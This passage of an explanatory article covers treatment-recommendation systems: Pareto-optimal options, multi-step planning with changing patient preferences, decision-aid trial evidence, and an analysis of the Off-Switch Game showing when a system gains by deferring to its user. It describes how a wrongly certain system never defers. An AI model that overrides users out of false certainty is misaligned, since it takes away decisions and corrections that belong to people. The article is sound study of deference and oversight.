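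Treatment 3 is best for a patient who judges each treatment by its worse score, which is a non-linear preference. More generally, each Pareto-optimal option is best under some scoring rule that never penalises an improvement, so a system that doesn't know which rule its users follow has to find all the Pareto-optimal options. This is harder over several steps, because a planner without fixed weights has to keep every continuation that could be part of a Pareto-optimal plan, while a planner with fixed weights can keep one best continuation for each state.

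*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all the efficient (Pareto-optimal) non-randomised policies for processes with a fixed number of steps, and tests it on an engineering problem. Linear programs of this kind normally allow randomised policies too, so they would leave out C, because a coin toss between A and B gives more relief at the same risk. To include C, a designer would have to compare the three treatments only with one another, which makes sense for a patient who would never choose by coin toss.

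### When preferences change during treatment

Lizotte and colleagues assumed that a patient's weights stay the same throughout treatment, but experience can change them. Someone with L = 20 might start with A, have a frightening reaction and no relief, and then refuse anything riskier than B. The resulting plan, A followed by B, is not best for any fixed L.

Lizotte and Laber allow for such changes by offering a set of treatments at each decision, an idea they take from Milani Fard and Pineau's *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2011). "Non-deterministic" here means that the user chooses freely from the set, not that the system picks at random. Milani Fard and Pineau worked with a single reward and built sets that gave near-optimal results even if the user always chose the worst action.

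With several rewards, whether a first treatment is a good choice depends on what the patient does next. Lizotte and Laber propose two rules for deciding which first treatments to keep as options. The permissive rule keeps a treatment if at least one way of continuing gives a plan that no alternative beats on every outcome. The cautious rule keeps it only if every continuation the system might offer gives such a plan.

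For the patient who can have two treatments, the permissive rule keeps both A and B as first treatments, while the cautious rule keeps only B. If the patient starts with A and then takes B, or stops, the result is worse by both measures than B followed by A. The cautious rule protects patients who might change their minds, but it withholds A from a patient with L = 10, for whom taking A twice is best.

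Lizotte and Laber compared several rules on the five starting drugs in the schizophrenia trial. Some versions ignored differences of up to 2.5 percentiles.

| Rule | Average number of drugs offered | Patient states with at least one drug ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weighting | 2.26 | 100% |
| Permissive | 4.14 | 68% |
| Permissive, ignoring small differences and removing poor trade-offs | 4.30 | 55% |
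| Cautious, ignoring small differences | 2.56 | 100% |

If two rules are acceptable, Lizotte and Laber favour the one that offers more choice. That preference seems doubtful here, since a patient who hears that four of the five drugs are reasonable has learned little. The cautious rule produces a list almost as short as the one from fixed weights, while allowing for changes of mind.

Ignoring small differences is risky when one outcome is death. Under the rule that Lizotte and Laber call practical domination, one treatment beats another if it is meaningfully better on some outcome and not meaningfully worse on any. Suppose a designer decides that differences of less than half a percentage point don't matter. A's extra 0.4-point risk of death then counts as negligible, and A beats B because it relieves far more patients. This settles a trade-off that the patient was supposed to make. Each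 outcome needs its own threshold, and the one for death needs as much thought as L.

Practical domination can also produce inconsistent lists. Treatment 1 can beat treatment 2, and treatment 2 can beat treatment 3, without treatment 1 beating treatment 3. Adding a treatment can then shorten the list. Lizotte and Laber therefore use a stricter test to remove options, and suggest that the system only warn users about the remaining practically dominated ones. With the half-point threshold, this patient would still see B, with a warning that it was a poor trade-off.

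### What a system gains by letting the user decide

In an assistance game, a machine and a person both try to maximise the person's utility function, but only the person knows it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0.

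If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over everything the robot thinks U might be gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side the value of the robot's own best choice. Deferring is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit lost by never acting and the expected harm caused by always acting.

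The patient makes the final choice, so a decision-support system has no off switch to protect. But a patient may follow a recommendation without thinking, in which case recommending A has much the same effect as choosing A for them. Suppose A's lead over B is 0.30 − 0.004L and every L from 20 to 100 is equally likely. Compared with B, recommending A gains 0.060 on average, and letting the patient choose gains 0.076. The difference, about 0.016, equals the value of asking the 1.3% question, because both reveal whether the patient's L is above or below 75.

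Deferring also helps if the system's model is incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may have information the robot lacks. For example, a patient may know that drowsiness would make them lose their job. Their answer to the 1.3% question would not reveal this, but they can consider it when choosing between A and B.

### User error and false certainty

The inequality assumes that people choose what is best for them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. If every patient has the same chance of picking the wrong treatment, deferring stops being worthwhile when that chance exceeds about 17%, the same limit as for a single answer to the 1.3% question.

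Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake, but with β inverted:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and a larger β means more errors. With errors of this kind, patients could choose wrongly about 26% of the time before deferring lost its advantage, because most of the mistakes would come from patients who had little to lose. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

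σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the user's choice responds to what the action is worth to them. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections, meaning choices that go against the system's best guess, happened at random. Deferring is therefore most useful when the system is very uncertain and the user's choices depend closely on what they want.

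A system that is wrongly certain about L calculates no benefit from letting the patient choose. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to L being 60. It calculates that A leads by 0.06 and that letting the patient choose, with a 5% chance of error, would lose 0.003. With no benefit to offset this loss, it recommends A. If the patient's L is actually 100, following that recommendation loses 0.10.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this with learning programs. In each of 1,000 simulations, a program learned from 30 noisy choices and then had to act, do nothing or defer. A program that kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Three programs that also represented their uncertainty sometimes deferred. They differed little from one another, and even a rough estimate of uncertainty gave much better results than none.

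They also consider the case where communication has a drawback. A system that is certain then never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. An uncertain system defers only if the expected gain outweighs the drawback. For the patient, the gain is worth 1.6 percentage points of relief. If making the decision would distress the patient more than losing that much relief, the system should recommend A.

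In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The range for L in a decision-support system should therefore match the evidence too. A range of 20 to 100 justifies asking about a 1.3% risk, but the system might present every treatment as equally plausible if the range were 1 to 10,000.

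### Do people decide better when they see the options?

Patients have used tools of this kind for decades. A patient decision aid, such as a leaflet, video or website, sets out the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters to them. The main summary of the evidence, the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

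*The Meaning of Screening* summarises the review and reports that decision aids raised knowledge scores by 12 points out of 100. People who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also more likely to choose in line with their own values if the aid included exercises to clarify those values. The review found no evidence that decision aids increased anxiety or regret. These findings support deferral, because the inequality requires users to understand the outcomes.

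Results for particular conditions vary more. *Interventions to Facilitate Shared Decision-Making Using Decision Aids* pooled trials in coronary heart disease and found that the aids improved knowledge by about one standard deviation and reduced decisional conflict (how unsure people feel about a choice) by a similar amount. But results varied so much between trials that these averages are a poor guide to the effect of any one aid. For breast reconstruction, *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* found possible improvements in knowledge, decisional conflict and satisfaction, but no effect on informed choice, regret or anxiety. This evidence was mostly of very low certainty. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, note that effects in cancer care have also been inconsistent across telephone, printed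 and web-based aids.

Lower decisional conflict is weak evidence of a better decision. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* cites a randomised trial in which conflict fell from 53 to 31 on a 100-point scale among men who used a decision aid, but stayed at about 50 among those who received the usual information. However, a patient with L = 50 might also feel much less conflict after a doctor confidently recommended B, the wrong treatment for that patient.

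None of the trials in the Cochrane review measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences (Jordan, 2024, *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*). There was also too little evidence on whether patients kept to the option they chose. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing (Cochrane, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*). The pooled results therefore show that decision aids are better than leaving people poorly informed, but not that a table of options is better than a recommendation based on the patient's own answers.

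### The costs of showing options

Showing options is subject to the same framing effects that make L hard to measure. A's risk of death can accurately be described as five times B's, which makes B sound better, or as only 4 in 1,000 higher, which makes A sound better. The wording of the threshold can also matter. Because of the ratio bias that Pinto-Prades and colleagues found, "13 in 1,000" may lead more patients to choose B than "1.3%" does. A system could show the figures in both forms and ask the patient to reconsider if their choice changes.

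Another drawback of showing options is that the list can get long. With up to two treatments in a row, the patient has seven plans to compare, and most real decisions have more steps. The system can safely remove any plan that is worse than another plan on every outcome, such as A followed by B. Removing more requires an assumption about the patient's preferences, for example that L is below 500, which rules out the option of no treatment. The system should state any such assumption so that the patient can reject it.

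Some patients want a recommendation, not just a table of probabilities. They may be too ill to compare risks, or have good reason to think they would choose badly. The system can still ask them the 1.3% question and base its recommendation on the answer. If a patient does not want to answer, the system has to choose under uncertainty about L, for example by minimizing maximum regret, and should state its assumptions.

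The designs suit different users.

| User | Suitable design | What the system does for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the risks and wants to decide | Options with a threshold | Shows the chances for A and B, and the 1.3% threshold |
| Wants advice and can answer a question | One question, then a recommendation | Asks about a 1.3% risk |
| Wants advice but cannot answer | A recommendation with its assumptions | Recommends A for L from 20 to 100, and says that B is better above 75 |
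| Has no settled preference | Options without a ranking | Explains what favours A and what favours B |
| May change their mind during treatment | A treatment set at each step | Warns before the first treatment that A then B is worse than B then A |
| Wants a compromise and rejects coin tosses | All Pareto-optimal treatments | Shows C as well as A and B |

A system often won't know in advance which kind of user it has, but it can ask whether the patient wants a recommendation. If so, it should probably ask about the 1.3% risk before naming a treatment, since a patient who has already heard "A" may be more inclined to accept A's risk.
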